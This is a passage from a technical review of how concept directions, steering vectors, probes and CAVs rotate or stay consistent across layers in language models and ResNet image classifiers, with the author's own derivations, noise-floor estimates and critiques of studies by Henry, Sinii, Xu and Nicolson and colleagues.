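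The code vectors give only indirect evidence for this remedy. They stopped working when the researcher shortened them to length 7, but the original search had no length limit, and the researcher did not repeat it with one. As the researcher points out, a search that penalised length might find perpendicular vectors that work at length 7. In a comparison of layers, the limit should also be proportional to the typical length of the activations at each layer, because the same limit would be tight at one layer and loose at another.

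Another proposal is to penalise changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text, again measured by KL divergence. This rules out vectors that reach the target but also disturb those predictions. The components that a null space leaves undetermined remain, because they don't affect predictions on any text.

Fabien tried an objective of this kind on GPT-2 XL, searching for a direction whose removal would make the model worse at continuing sentences such as "She forgot" with "her" rather than "his", while leaving its predictions on unrelated text unchanged. The resulting direction was never close to the one from CDE and was always worse at closing the gap between "her" and "his" on new sentences. Fabien suspected that the loss provided too little information and rewarded extreme probabilities for a few answers. Because the main objective had also changed, the failure is only weak evidence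 about the penalty itself. The experiment did not measure whether repeated runs agreed.

Several restarts show whether the optimisation finds different vectors, and keeping the run with the lowest loss helps if some runs got stuck at poor optima. If all runs do equally well, their vectors can be averaged, provided the solutions lie on a flat set. Each vector then consists of a part common to all runs and a part left over from its own starting point. By the formula for noisy estimates, if the vectors from two runs have a cosine of 0.2, two averages of five runs each have a cosine of 0.56, and reaching 0.9 takes 36 runs per average (own calculation). On a curved set, averaging can destroy the effect, as it did with the code vectors. For CDE and CCS, the vectors must be given the same sign before averaging.

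Instead of starting at random, one can start from the mean difference at the same layer or from the optimised vector of the layer before. None of the experiments above compares such starts with random ones, but the linear case shows what to expect. Plain gradient descent never changes the part of the vector that lies in the null space, so it ends at

$$v_{\text{end}} = v_{\text{min}} + z_0$$

where $v_{\text{min}}$ is the shortest solution and $z_0$ is the null-space part of the starting vector (own derivation). A start at zero therefore has the same effect as a small penalty on length. This no longer holds exactly for Adam, the optimiser that Sinii and colleagues used, because Adam rescales each entry separately.

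Starting every run from the mean difference, so that $z_0$ is always the same, makes the result reproducible, but it also makes the optimised vector resemble the mean difference in ways the objective does not require. Starting from the neighbouring layer's vector is a more serious problem for a study of stability, because the shared starting point can inflate the similarity between layers. Suppose that 90% of the squared length of both final vectors comes from the same $z_0$, that this component has no effect on the output, and that the remaining parts are perpendicular to it and to each other. The cosine between the two layers' vectors is then 0.9, although everything that affects the output has changed (own example).

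To check whether similarity between neighbouring layers comes from the starting point, a researcher can train the layer 10 vector once from layer 9's vector and several times from random vectors of the same length. If only the first result resembles layer 9's vector, the similarity came from the starting point. The noise floor for optimised vectors also has to come from runs that differ in both their examples and their random seeds, because reusing one starting point would hide the variation between runs.

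## How concept directions turn from one layer to the next in language models

Henry computed mean differences for 17 concepts in each of 29 language models, giving 493 combinations of concept and model. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts include sentiment, negation, urgency and deception, and each has about 250 pairs. Every vector comes from the activations at the last token of each sentence.

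### Cutting the network into regions

Most of Henry's figures describe regions, which are stretches of consecutive layers. Where a region begins and ends depends on how well the two groups of sentences separate at each layer:

$$S(l) = \frac{\|d_l\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_+ + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_-\right)}}$$

Here $d_l$ is the difference between the two groups' means at layer $l$, and $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the groups' covariances. The score is the distance between the means divided by the typical distance of a sentence from its own group's mean.

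As depth increases, the score usually rises to one or more peaks, and the low points between peaks mark the boundaries between regions. For example, if separation in a 28-layer model peaks at layers 8 and 22, with a low point at layer 14, one region runs from the first layer to layer 14 and the other covers the rest. The regions cover the whole network, including early layers where the groups barely separate. Henry calls these regions concept allocation zones, and calls the record of directions within one zone a Geometric Evolution Map. The 493 combinations have an average of 2.21 regions each, and 113 of them have only one.

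Three averages summarise how far the vectors turn.

| Layers compared | Mean absolute cosine | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layer of a region | 0.285 | 73° |
| Neighbouring layers with the largest turn | 0.620 | 52° |
| Last layer of a region and the layer after it | 0.828 | 34° |

Henry reports the second figure as a turn of 0.380, which is 1 minus the absolute cosine. The third figure covers only 598 of the 1,091 regions. The other 493 end at the network's final layer, so the calculation compares that layer with itself, which always gives 1. Including them would raise the average to 0.906.

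The cosine between the starting and ending directions is below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. The mean difference after a layer is the mean difference before it plus whatever the layer adds, so a turn of 52 degrees requires an addition at least 0.78 times as long as the existing vector (own calculation). One layer can therefore contribute almost as much to the new vector as all earlier layers together.

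The start-to-end cosine, however, gives little information about neighbouring layers. In a region of eleven layers, or ten steps, with a start-to-end cosine of 0.285, neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.99 if all ten turns are equal and lie in one plane. If each turn is instead perpendicular to everything before it, the cosine between neighbours is 0.88 (own calculation). Where a single region covers the whole network, the start-to-end cosine compares the first layer with the last.

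How far concept directions turn varies considerably between models. The average start-to-end cosine is about 0.10 in GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium and 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B. It does not rise or fall consistently with model size. Across five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, it rises from 0.40 to 0.49 and then falls to 0.33. Directions turn more per layer in shallow models. Henry gives a rate of 0.586 for GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and 0.118 for gemma-2-9b, which has 42. Directions for formality and credibility turn least within their regions.

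### How much of the turning could be an artefact

Henry compares the observed start-to-end cosine of 0.285 with a noise floor of 0.970, the average for seven models. That floor comes from the layer where the groups separate best, so the floor at a region's first layer, which is the relevant one, is probably lower.

If the true direction stayed the same and the noise at the two layers was independent, an average cosine of 0.285 would require a floor of only about 0.04 at the first layer (own calculation). A vector that unreliable is almost pure noise. This may happen near the input for some concepts, but it is unlikely to be typical.

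Noise could explain the largest single-layer turn more easily. If two neighbouring layers had floors of about 0.45 and independent noise, the cosine between their directions would be 0.62 even without a real turn (own calculation). Chance is also more likely to have inflated the largest of many turns than an ordinary one. Calculating a floor for each layer would settle whether noise explains the turn, and would require no new data from the models.

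The floor of 0.760 for gemma-2-2b shows that a mean difference can perform badly even where the concept is easy to detect. Probes trained on half of that model's pairs ranked sentences from the other half almost perfectly for the best concepts and well for the worst. But the cosine between the mean differences from the two halves was only 0.62 to 0.90, depending on the concept. Henry attributes this to the wide spread of the differences within pairs, which vary along the equivalent of 20 to 78 axes in gemma-2-2b, compared with 3 to 14 in other model families.

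The agreement between two mean differences, each computed from $n$ pairs, approximately follows

$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n}$$

This is the earlier formula for noisy estimates, with $c$ as the noise of a single pair relative to the true difference. The median $c$ is about 49 for gemma-2-2b and 3.3 for GPT-2. An agreement of 0.95 requires $19c$ pairs, which is about 930 for a typical concept in gemma-2-2b and 63 in GPT-2 (own calculation). For deception, agency, authorisation and threat severity, the projected number in gemma-2-2b is between 1,272 and 1,486. These pair counts are extrapolated from a fitted curve, and a separate pilot produced a higher $c$ of 81, which would require more pairs.

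Henry did not measure a floor for gemma-2-9b, the model whose concept directions turn most slowly. Its 42 layers probably account for much of that slowness. But if its estimates are as noisy as those for the smaller Gemma model, some of the apparent stability may be noise that the residual stream carries from layer to layer. Checking this would require a split-half test, because carried-over noise can also make the sequence of vectors smooth.

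All of these cosines are absolute values, so a vector that turned by 180 degrees would count as not having turned. A negative cosine would be a real finding, because the labels are the same at every layer, and swapping them reverses both vectors and leaves the cosine between them unchanged. Henry argues that the sign of a mean difference depends only on which group has the positive label, which is true at one layer but doesn't apply to comparisons between layers. If the cosine were negative, a monitor that uses the earlier layer's vector would rank the later layer's examples the wrong way round. Such a reversal could also build up gradually over a whole region.

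Finally, the start-to-end cosine depends on how finely the method divides the network. In a hypothetical example, suppose a vector turns by 8 degrees per layer in one plane for ten steps. The start-to-end cosine is 0.17 if the method treats this as one region, but 0.77 in each region if it splits the steps into two regions of five. In Henry's data, the number of layers in a region has a correlation of −0.53 with its start-to-end cosine. The mean also rises from 0.285 to 0.342 when every region counts equally, instead of every combination of concept and model. The settings that determine the number of regions are software defaults, and Henry did not test others.

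The largest single-layer turn has almost no correlation with region length (−0.07). It is the better measure for a study of neighbouring layers, although it is more sensitive to noise.

### Whether directions settle at the end of a region

Henry calls the vector at a region's last layer the "settled direction". Its rotation may have slowed by that layer, but the next layer still turns it by about 34 degrees on average, and only 51.7% of the 598 cosines exceed 0.85.

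Even the slowing is uncertain. The largest of ten turns exceeds a typical one in any network, so comparing the step out of a region with the largest turn makes the step look small. If the ten turns were random and spread evenly between 0 and 0.42, the largest would average 0.38 and an ordinary one 0.21 (own calculation). The step out of a region averages 0.17. Henry also gives a mean rotation of 0.295 per layer within regions, which would indicate real slowing if it averages over all steps. However, ten perpendicular turns of that size would reduce the start-to-end cosine to 0.03, so the figure may instead average the largest turn of each region.

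The end of a region is also a poor place to extract a vector. Except in the deepest region, the separation score is at a low point there, so the group averages are close together relative to the scatter and the mean difference is noisy. If the difference is also short in absolute terms, even a modest change made by the next layer turns it by a large angle.

Henry tested the settled direction by comparing two ablations. In the first, Henry took the vector from each region's last layer, after the turn, and removed it from the activations at the following layer, or at the final layer if the region ended there. In the second, Henry took the vector from each region's separation peak and removed it at that same layer. The first ablation left less separation at the network's final layer in 341 of 493 combinations (69%), and for a majority of concepts in 21 of the 29 models.

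However, the first version always acts at least as deep in the network as the second, so later layers have less opportunity to rebuild the separation. Henry therefore also compared the settled direction with a vector from another layer at nearly the same depth, using one such layer for each region. The settled direction did better in only 263 of 493 combinations (53%), which is close to chance. The advantage seems to have come from depth rather than from the direction having stopped turning.

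This control is also limited because there are no layers after the final one, so in 453 combinations at least one comparison layer had to come from inside a region. In the other 40, the settled direction won only 16 times, but 17 of those 40 come from a single model with faulty stored data. A different control compared the settled direction with randomly placed layers in 13 models and gave 169 wins out of 221. That result isn't enough to support the claim, because the random layers were not matched for depth.

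The removal test also has an odd result. For a region that ends at the final layer, the settled direction is that layer's own mean difference, and Henry measures separation at the same layer. Removing the direction should therefore make the group averages equal there (own derivation). Yet in a further experiment on three models, removing just the deepest region's vector only partly suppressed the separation. Perhaps the vector was removed from slightly different activations than those that produced it, for instance on the other side of a normalisation step. The test does show that the settled direction matters, since removing it reduced separation by 66% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions.

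*Geometric Evolution Maps* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its second version, of August 2026, withdraws several claims from the first. In an earlier form of the depth control, the settled direction won in 88% of combinations, but that control compared removals at several layers with a removal at one. Henry also withdrew a claimed difference between two types of attention, because it disappeared when the corpus grew and some models gave different results on remeasurement. In one small model, pythia-160m, the share of concepts for which the settled direction beat the peak fell from 59% to 29% with the same number of pairs, and the cause is unknown. The general finding that mean differences turn a long way is much less sensitive to such changes than the comparisons between layers.

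To check roughly how precisely the end of a turn can be located, Henry selected the layer separately from each half of the pairs. The two choices agreed in only 55% of cases. However, selecting the layer on one half and testing it on the other hardly changed the advantage over the peak, so choosing exactly the right layer seems to matter little.

### Smoother changes in later layers

Early work on steering had already suggested that concept vectors change less between later layers. An informal experiment on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, used mean-difference vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and power-seeking. The vectors were computed from activations at the answer token, using pairs of prompts that gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question. Neighbouring layers gave similar vectors after about layer 11, but not before. The proposed explanation was that the model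 has extracted the abstract concept by then, so its representation stays consistent.

The vectors from early layers in that experiment may have had little to do with behaviour. Near the input, the activation at an answer token mostly represents the token itself. Any difference between the two groups in how often each answer letter appeared would dominate the mean difference until later layers added information about what the answer means.

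In two-dimensional projections, the layers' vectors often traced a U shape, with the bend at about layer 11 or 12. A steady drift across layers is enough to produce this shape, so it isn't separate evidence of a turning point. If similarity simply declines with the distance between layers, the projection's main axis puts the layers in order, and its second axis separates the middle layers from both ends.

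A similar pattern appears in newer models. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, studied a vector for explaining things by analogy in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The vector is the average activation for prompts such as "Explain bar codes using an analogy" minus the average for prompts that request a literal or technical explanation. It changes rapidly from layer to layer during what Xu calls the computation phase, then keeps a stable direction during the propagation phase.

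Xu tested steering at every layer on 100 development prompts, without using the cosines to choose, and the best layers were consistently near the transition. So the layer with the most stable direction is not necessarily the best one to steer. One likely reason is that a vector added late can affect only the few layers that remain. Xu suggests that at the transition the model has computed the concept but not yet selected particular words.

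The prompts complicate this interpretation because every prompt in one group explicitly asks for an analogy. The vector may therefore partly represent the instruction, as some of Braun's highly reproducible vectors probably did. The vector also has a component along the output direction for the word "Imagine", which many analogies begin with. At high steering strengths this component made the model's text collapse, and Xu removed it. A stable direction near the end of a network can thus include a preference for particular words as well as the concept.

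Henry's region boundaries fit the same trend. The cosine for the step from a region to the next layer averages 0.814 for the first region, then 0.844, 0.863 and 0.905 for the second, third and fourth. The 0.905 average comes from only 12 regions. All three results concern mean differences, and none alone shows why the changes become smaller.

### What a smooth stretch can mean

The cosine between mean differences at neighbouring layers depends only on the ratio between the length of what the layer adds at right angles to the existing mean difference and the length of what remains along it. Layers that do very different things can have the same ratio, as in the table, where every cosine is 0.995 (own examples). A high cosine therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has finished computing the concept.

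| Existing length | Written along the vector | Written at right angles | New length | Effect on the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 10.0 | Almost none |
| 10 | +10 | 2 | 20.1 | Doubles it |
| 50 | 0 | 5 | 50.2 | Adds a substantial new component to a long vector |
| 10 | −8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | Erases four fifths of it |

Only the first case matches the idea of a layer that leaves a finished concept alone. In the second, the layer is still strengthening the concept. In the third, the layer adds five times as much at right angles to the concept vector as in the first, and this addition looks small only because the vector is already long. In the fourth, the network is removing the concept while the concept's direction appears perfectly stable.

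The length of the mean difference distinguishes the second and fourth cases from the others. Comparing the write's length with the average length of writes in earlier layers would help identify the third. Researchers should therefore report both lengths alongside the cosine. Henry's separation score divides the length of the mean difference by the scatter, so it can fall either because the mean difference shrinks or because unrelated activity grows.

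A direction may also be stable across layers but represent the wrong concept. In the original data for exfiltration (the secret removal of information), about 72% of pairs had reversed labels. If the errors were random, the mean difference would point backwards and be 44% as long as the correct one (own calculation). It would still turn from layer to layer in almost the same way, only with more noise, so comparing layers could not have revealed the error. Henry corrected the labels before computing the current figures.

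Interventions provide better evidence of how later layers use a vector. In three models, Henry removed the vectors of the earlier regions and measured separation at the end of the deepest region. Separation fell in 37 of 42 cases. The average reduction was 40% in Qwen2.5-7B and 15% in GPT-2 XL. The later representation therefore depends partly on the earlier one, even though their directions can be far apart.

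Related evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, used such dictionaries to make models follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. For one important vector in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B, the researchers found similar vectors in the dictionaries of neighbouring layers. The similarity and the steering effect declined with distance from layer 28.

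They then added the layer 28 vector at earlier layers, and it steered the model about as strongly as it did at layer 28, as one would expect if the layers in between preserve most of the vector. This doesn't show that the model had already formed the concept at those earlier layers, because an added vector can persist through layers that don't normally produce it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the pattern mainly forms and acts between layers 26 and 29.

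In a small experiment that Henry mentions, the settled direction for sentiment was the strongest vector to add at a single point in the early and middle regions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the deep region, adding one fixed direction had almost no effect, while adding each layer's own mean difference had the strongest effect of all. The experiment covered one concept in one model, and nobody independently confirmed that the text stayed coherent at the highest strength. If the result holds more widely, following a direction as it turns would matter most in the deep region, where a single vector looks like a safe choice. The test also needs a control for total strength, since adding a vector at several layers is a larger intervention than adding one at a single layer.

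### Vectors trained separately at each layer

Sinii and colleagues provide a table of similarities between layers for their vectors trained by reinforcement learning. It looks comparable to the figures for mean differences, but it measures something else. Let $s_i$ be the vector trained at layer $i$. They add it there, run the model up to a later layer $l$, and record how much it changes the activation at each token $x$. If $\Delta_{i \to l}(x)$ is this change, the entry in the table, which they call Diff-Vector similarity, is the average over tokens of

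$$\cos\big(\Delta_{i \to l}(x),\; s_l\big)$$

This compares the vector trained at layer $l$ with the earlier vector after the network has transformed it, so it is not the cosine between $s_i$ and $s_l$.

The two measures can give very different values for mean differences. If a layer multiplies activations by a matrix $M$, the mean difference $d$ becomes $Md$ at the next layer. Transforming the earlier vector therefore gives exactly the new one, and their similarity is 1 however far the direction has turned. In the earlier example of a layer that doubles one entry and halves the other, the direct cosine between mean differences was 0.86, but the similarity after transformation would be 1. A low value for trained vectors therefore means that training at the next layer did not find the transformed version of the earlier vector, not that trained vectors turn faster than mean differences.

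In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the similarity between concept vectors from adjacent layers ranges from 0.17 to 0.68, with an average of 0.45 (own calculation from their table). Similarity falls as the layers get further apart. The layer 10 vector has a similarity of 0.51 with the layer 11 vector, but 0.21 with the layer 15 vector.

Some of the shortfall comes from averaging over tokens, because the same added vector changes different tokens in slightly different directions. For example, the similarity between layers 12 and 13 is 0.56. The changes at individual tokens have an average cosine of 0.85 with their common direction, so the common direction has a cosine of about 0.56/0.85 = 0.66 with the trained vector (own calculation, assuming changes of similar length).

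The table also only loosely limits the direct cosine. A similarity of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees. If the layer turned the added vector by 20 degrees, the angle between the two trained vectors could be anywhere from 43 to 83 degrees, which gives a cosine between 0.73 and 0.12 (own calculation). Publishing the direct cosines would remove this uncertainty.

The values near the end of the network show that similarity has little to do with success. The accuracies below are averages over six sets of mathematics problems. Without a vector, the model scored 14.3% under the same sampling conditions.

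| Layer | Accuracy with that layer's vector | Similarity to the next layer's vector |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 35.5% | 0.48 |
| 23 | 20.9% | 0.68 |
| 24 | 21.1% | 0.17 |
| 25 | 38.2% | 0.48 |
| 26 | 36.9% | 0.24 |
| 27 | 29.4% | – |

In the table, similarity is highest between the vectors from layers 23 and 24, which both work poorly. It is lowest between those from layers 24 and 25, and accuracy recovers at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the poor performance to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. A vector they trained just after that step performed about as well as the one from layer 25. The low similarity therefore occurs where this step interferes with the vectors, and need not reflect a change in how the model represents mathematical reasoning.

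The low value between layers 26 and 27 has a different explanation. The two vectors improve the same scores by partly different means, so there is no reason to expect them to be parallel. Layer 27 is the last layer, so its vector can affect the output only by directly changing the scores for the next token. It mostly makes the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain. The layer 26 vector still passes through one layer, and much of its effect depends on the computation there. This vector makes words such as "calculations" and the symbols that begin comments in Python code more likely.

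In the other model, Llama3.1-8B-It, the last layer's vector promotes "Step" instead, and its gain is smaller. The effect of a vector trained at the last layer thus depends on how the model usually starts an answer.

### What is different about probe weights

Henry's data allow probes to be compared with mean differences within a layer, but not between neighbouring layers. In six models, Henry trained logistic regression and linear discriminants on the same activations used to compute the mean differences, then tested all three methods on unseen sentences. The probability that a random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it averaged 0.998 for logistic regression, 0.997 for linear discriminants and 0.965 for mean differences.

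The gap between the mean difference and logistic regression comes mostly from a minority of cases. In 54 of the 102 combinations of concept and model, the mean difference reached 0.99, and logistic regression added only 0.002. In the 22 where the mean difference scored below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119. Most of the difficult cases involve deception, threat severity, causation or authorisation. For the last three, the information was clearly present in the activations, but the mean difference extracted it poorly. Tracking the mean difference through the layers may therefore miss changes in information that a probe would use.

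High accuracy doesn't make the probe's own direction reliable either. These probes had only 400 training examples in 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, so many weight vectors separate the examples perfectly, and the regularization penalty largely determines which one training returns.

The most useful measurement would compare both the directions of neighbouring layers' probes and their performance. A researcher could train a probe at each layer with the same effective penalty, then compare the cosine between neighbouring layers' weights with the cosine between probes trained on separate halves of the data at each layer. Applying each probe to the next layer's activations would show whether a low cosine matters in practice. If the old probe ranks unseen examples as well as a newly trained one, the turn is harmless for monitoring, although the decision threshold may need to change.

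## Whether vectors at two layers of an image classifier have the same effect

Nicolson and colleagues compare vectors from different layers by their effect on the network, which works even if the layers differ in size. Let $f$ be the function that turns an activation $a$ at one layer into the activation at a later layer. A vector $v_1$ at the first layer and a vector $v_2$ at the second are consistent if

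$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every activation $a$.

### What exact equality requires

Nicolson and colleagues prove that two such vectors exist only if $f$ has the form

$$f(a) = p(a) + Ma + b$$

where $M$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant vector and $p$ is periodic along $v_1$, meaning that $p(a + v_1) = p(a)$ everywhere. Their proof differentiates the definition. Since $v_2$ doesn't depend on $a$, the derivative of $f$ must be the same at $a + v_1$ as at $a$. They split this repeating derivative into its average and an oscillating part, and integrate both.

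A shorter proof uses no derivatives (own derivation). Let $M$ be any matrix for which $Mv_1 = v_2$, and let $p(a) = f(a) - Ma$. Then $p(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 - Ma - v_2 = p(a)$, so $p$ is periodic with period $v_1$. Conversely, any $f$ of this form changes by $Mv_1$ when $v_1$ is added to $a$. Nicolson and colleagues require $M$ to be non-zero, but the exact condition is that $Mv_1$ is non-zero.

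They think a network is unlikely to contain a periodic function whose period happens to match a concept vector. However, a function that doesn't change along $v_1$ also counts as periodic, so the network can be highly non-linear in every other direction as long as it responds linearly to the concept.

For ReLU networks, this is the only possibility (own derivation). A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces. Along any straight line, its output is eventually linear in both directions, and a periodic function that is eventually linear must be constant. Moving any distance $t$ along $v_1$ must then change the later activation by exactly $tv_2$. If a ReLU between the two layers switches on or off along the way, other ReLUs must also switch and cancel its effect.

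The theorem covers every point in the activation space, including points that no image produces. Restricting the definition to real images makes it only slightly easier to satisfy. For a tiny step, the change in the later activation is $J(a)v_1$, where $J(a)$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at $a$. Different images activate different ReLUs, so this change usually differs between images, but the definition requires the same $v_2$ for all of them.

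In a residual block, $f(a) = a + g(a)$, where $g$ is what the block adds. Substituting this into the definition with the same vector $v$ at both layers gives

$$g(a + v) = g(a)$$

for every $a$ (own derivation). The same vector therefore serves both layers exactly only if the block's contribution is unchanged when the activation moves by that vector. A block that uses the concept to compute something new breaks this condition. If its contribution changes by the same amount $w$ for every input, the layers are still consistent, but the second vector is $v + w$.

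In a transformer, even a block that doesn't use the concept will normally fail this test. The block normalises the activation before using it, so adding $v$ slightly rescales everything else the block receives. ResNet-50 complicates the test further by applying a ReLU to the sum $a + g(a)$.

### Five vectors in ResNet-50

Nicolson and colleagues measured how far trained vectors are from exact consistency. They took a "striped" CAV at one layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet photographs, added it to the activations, and ran the network to the next layer under study. The consistency error is the distance between the result and the activation obtained by adding a second vector there directly:

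$$\|f(a + v_1) - (f(a) + v_2)\|$$

They scaled each vector to 1% of the average activation length at its layer to keep the altered activations close to normal ones. The table describes the five choices of $v_2$ they compared.

| Second vector | Construction | Consistency error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Gradient descent on the error, starting from a CAV trained at the later layer | Lowest, but above zero |
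| Trained CAV | Classifier for "striped" at the later layer, with a different random set | Higher than the optimised vector |
| Projected | Output of $f$ when its input is $v_1$ itself | Above zero |
| Random CAV | Classifier trained on two sets of random images | Higher than the trained CAV |
| Random direction | Randomly drawn entries | Included as an upper bound |

The errors of the trained and optimised vectors have different causes. Let $\Delta(a) = f(a + v_1) - f(a)$ be the change that the first vector causes for one image, and $\bar\Delta$ its average over images. The mean squared error is then

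$$\|\bar\Delta - v_2\|^2 + \text{mean of } \|\Delta(a) - \bar\Delta\|^2$$

(own derivation). The first term is zero if $v_2$ equals the average change. The second measures how much the response varies between images, and no choice of $v_2$ can reduce it. The optimised vector's error comes mostly from the second term, although a mismatch in length may also contribute. The trained CAV's extra error comes from the first term, so the training method, rather than the network, causes part of the inconsistency.

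This also makes the best second vector easy to find. With squared errors, it is the average change, rescaled if its length is fixed. Nicolson and colleagues minimised the unsquared distance, but their searches from different starting points gave nearly identical errors, which they interpret as a sign that the searches reached the global minimum.

Having a lower error than a random vector is a low standard. If $v_2$ has the same length as the change and a cosine of $c$ with it, the error is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times that length (own derivation). A random direction has an error of 141%, and a vector with a cosine of 0.5 has an error of 100%, the same as adding nothing at the later layer. Even a vector with a cosine of 0.9 has an error of 45%, which would look large on a plot. Nicolson and colleagues also varied the length of $v_2$ from zero to twice the default, and the best length didn't reduce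 the error substantially.

The projected vector is a poor benchmark because the projection can add a constant term. If $f(a) = Ma + b$, the correct second vector is $Mv_1$, but applying $f$ to $v_1$ gives $Mv_1 + b$. The benchmark can therefore have a large error even when exactly consistent vectors exist. Subtracting $f(0)$, which equals $b$, would remove the error in this case (own derivation).

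Sampling noise also contributes to the trained CAV's error, because the classifiers at the two layers used different random images. In layer 4.1 of ResNet-50, individual "striped" vectors put most of their weight on different parts of the image, depending on the set of random images. The average of many vectors spread its weight evenly. Repeating the comparison with averaged vectors would show how much of the error comes from the random images.

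Nicolson and colleagues suggest that CAVs from different layers represent different components of a concept. As evidence, they generated images that maximise the dot product between a layer's activation and its CAV. For "car", the images showed box-like shapes for early layers and recognisable car parts for later ones. These images fit the explanation, but the consistency error can't confirm it, because noise or a poorly trained vector would also raise the error.

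### An approximate version

Vectors at two layers don't have exactly the same effect if their effects differ on even one image. Suppose a concept vector raises one entry of the activation by 1, and a ReLU passes this increase on for 95 of 100 images but blocks it for the other five (own example). No vector at the later layer has exactly the same effect on all 100 images, but one that adds 0.95 accounts for 95% of the mean squared change. If the ReLU blocked the increase for half the images, the best vector would account for only 50%.

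This share can be calculated for any pair of layers as

$$\frac{\|\bar\Delta\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|\Delta(a)\|^2}$$

This share equals 1 if all images respond identically and is close to 0 if their responses cancel out. A high share would mean that one vector can describe the concept's effect at the later layer almost as well as a separate vector for each image. The cosine between $\bar\Delta$ and the trained CAV would then show whether the CAV points in the same direction as that vector. Unlike the cosine between the two original vectors, this cosine is defined even if the layers differ in size.

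The definition is also stricter than necessary for explaining the network's output, because the remaining layers may ignore some differences between activations. A researcher who cares only about the output could compare the class scores after each addition and report the typical difference for images not used in training.

### Contradictory TCAV scores

The TCAV score is a much looser test of equal effect, since it counts only the images for which a small step raises the class output. By the chain rule, the sensitivities at the two layers are

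$$S_1 = \nabla h \cdot J(a)v_1, \qquad S_2 = \nabla h \cdot v_2$$

where $\nabla h$ is the gradient of the class output at the later layer (own derivation). If $v_2$ were equal to $J(a)v_1$ for every image, the scores would be identical. When two layers give contradictory scores, the classifier at the later layer has therefore found a vector that differs from the transformed earlier one in a way that matters to the class.

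Nicolson and colleagues looked for contradictions between layers in a small convolutional network trained on Elements, a synthetic dataset they created. Each picture contains four shapes with various colours and textures, and a class is a combination such as "solid red squares". For this class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. The classifiers used to extract the vectors were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, so poor detection doesn't explain the contradiction.

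The positive score is probably the misleading one. Crosses are not part of the dataset's definition of "solid red squares", and the network classifies almost every picture correctly, so a cross is unlikely to count towards the class.

In ResNet-50, "striped" positively influenced the classes "tiger" and "leopard" at layer 4.1, but at earlier layers the classes did not appear sensitive to it. The classifiers were over 96% accurate in this case. Someone who tested only an earlier layer would conclude that stripes don't matter for recognising tigers.

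A third case comes from a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. Some photographs contain a ruler, which could mislead the network. The TCAV score for the ruler concept was above the level for random vectors at layer 3.4 and below it at layer 4.2, although the accuracies of the classifiers at the two layers differed by less than 1%. This case is weaker evidence because layer 4.2 is the last convolutional layer, which Nicolson and colleagues excluded from their other TCAV tests.

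They excluded it because only average pooling and a linear layer normally follow it, so the gradient is the same for every image and the score from a single CAV must be 0 or 1. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes the same behaviour in the last layers of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. Averaging over repeated runs can give an intermediate score such as 0.7, but this means that 70% of the vectors had a positive effect, not that the effect was positive for 70% of the images.

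To measure how common contradictions are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a TCAV layer consistency score,

$$|2q - 1|$$

where $q$ is the share of layers whose TCAV score lies above the average for random CAVs. The score is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they are evenly split.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
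| Combinations scoring 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Combinations scoring 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The mean consistency scores imply that about 8% of layers on Elements and 7% on ImageNet differ from the majority for their combination (own calculation). If the direction of influence were random at each of eight layers, the mean score would be 0.27. These figures suggest that the direction is the same at most layers, although a substantial minority of combinations have conflicting results. *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists inconsistent scores at adjacent layers as a frequent problem with CAVs.

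However, the consistency score doesn't measure agreement between neighbouring layers, because it ignores their order. If the first four of eight layers have low scores and the last four have high scores, only one neighbouring pair disagrees, whereas all seven pairs disagree if high and low scores alternate. The consistency score is 0 in both cases (own example). Counting changes between adjacent layers would distinguish gradual development from erratic results.

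### Does the mean difference help?

The extraction method affects agreement between layers, but a more reproducible vector doesn't always improve it. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, compared mean differences with SVMs in four networks and five datasets. They measured a layer's agreement with the penultimate layer as 1 minus the absolute difference between the two layers' TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. In the image classifiers, the penultimate layer is the average-pooling layer just before the output.

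Agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the last few layers before the reference layer. Vectors from mean differences usually agreed better than those from SVMs, but on ImageNet, where the concept was stripes, they agreed less well in nine of the 15 comparisons. Agreement can fall quickly, as it did in ResNet-50.

| Layer compared with average pooling | Mean difference | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
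| 4.1 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 4.0 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 3.4 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The perfect agreement at layer 4.2 follows from the architecture. Average pooling is linear, so it turns the mean difference at one layer into the mean difference at the next, but it does not do this for SVM weights (own derivation). Layer 4.1 is therefore the first informative comparison for mean differences.

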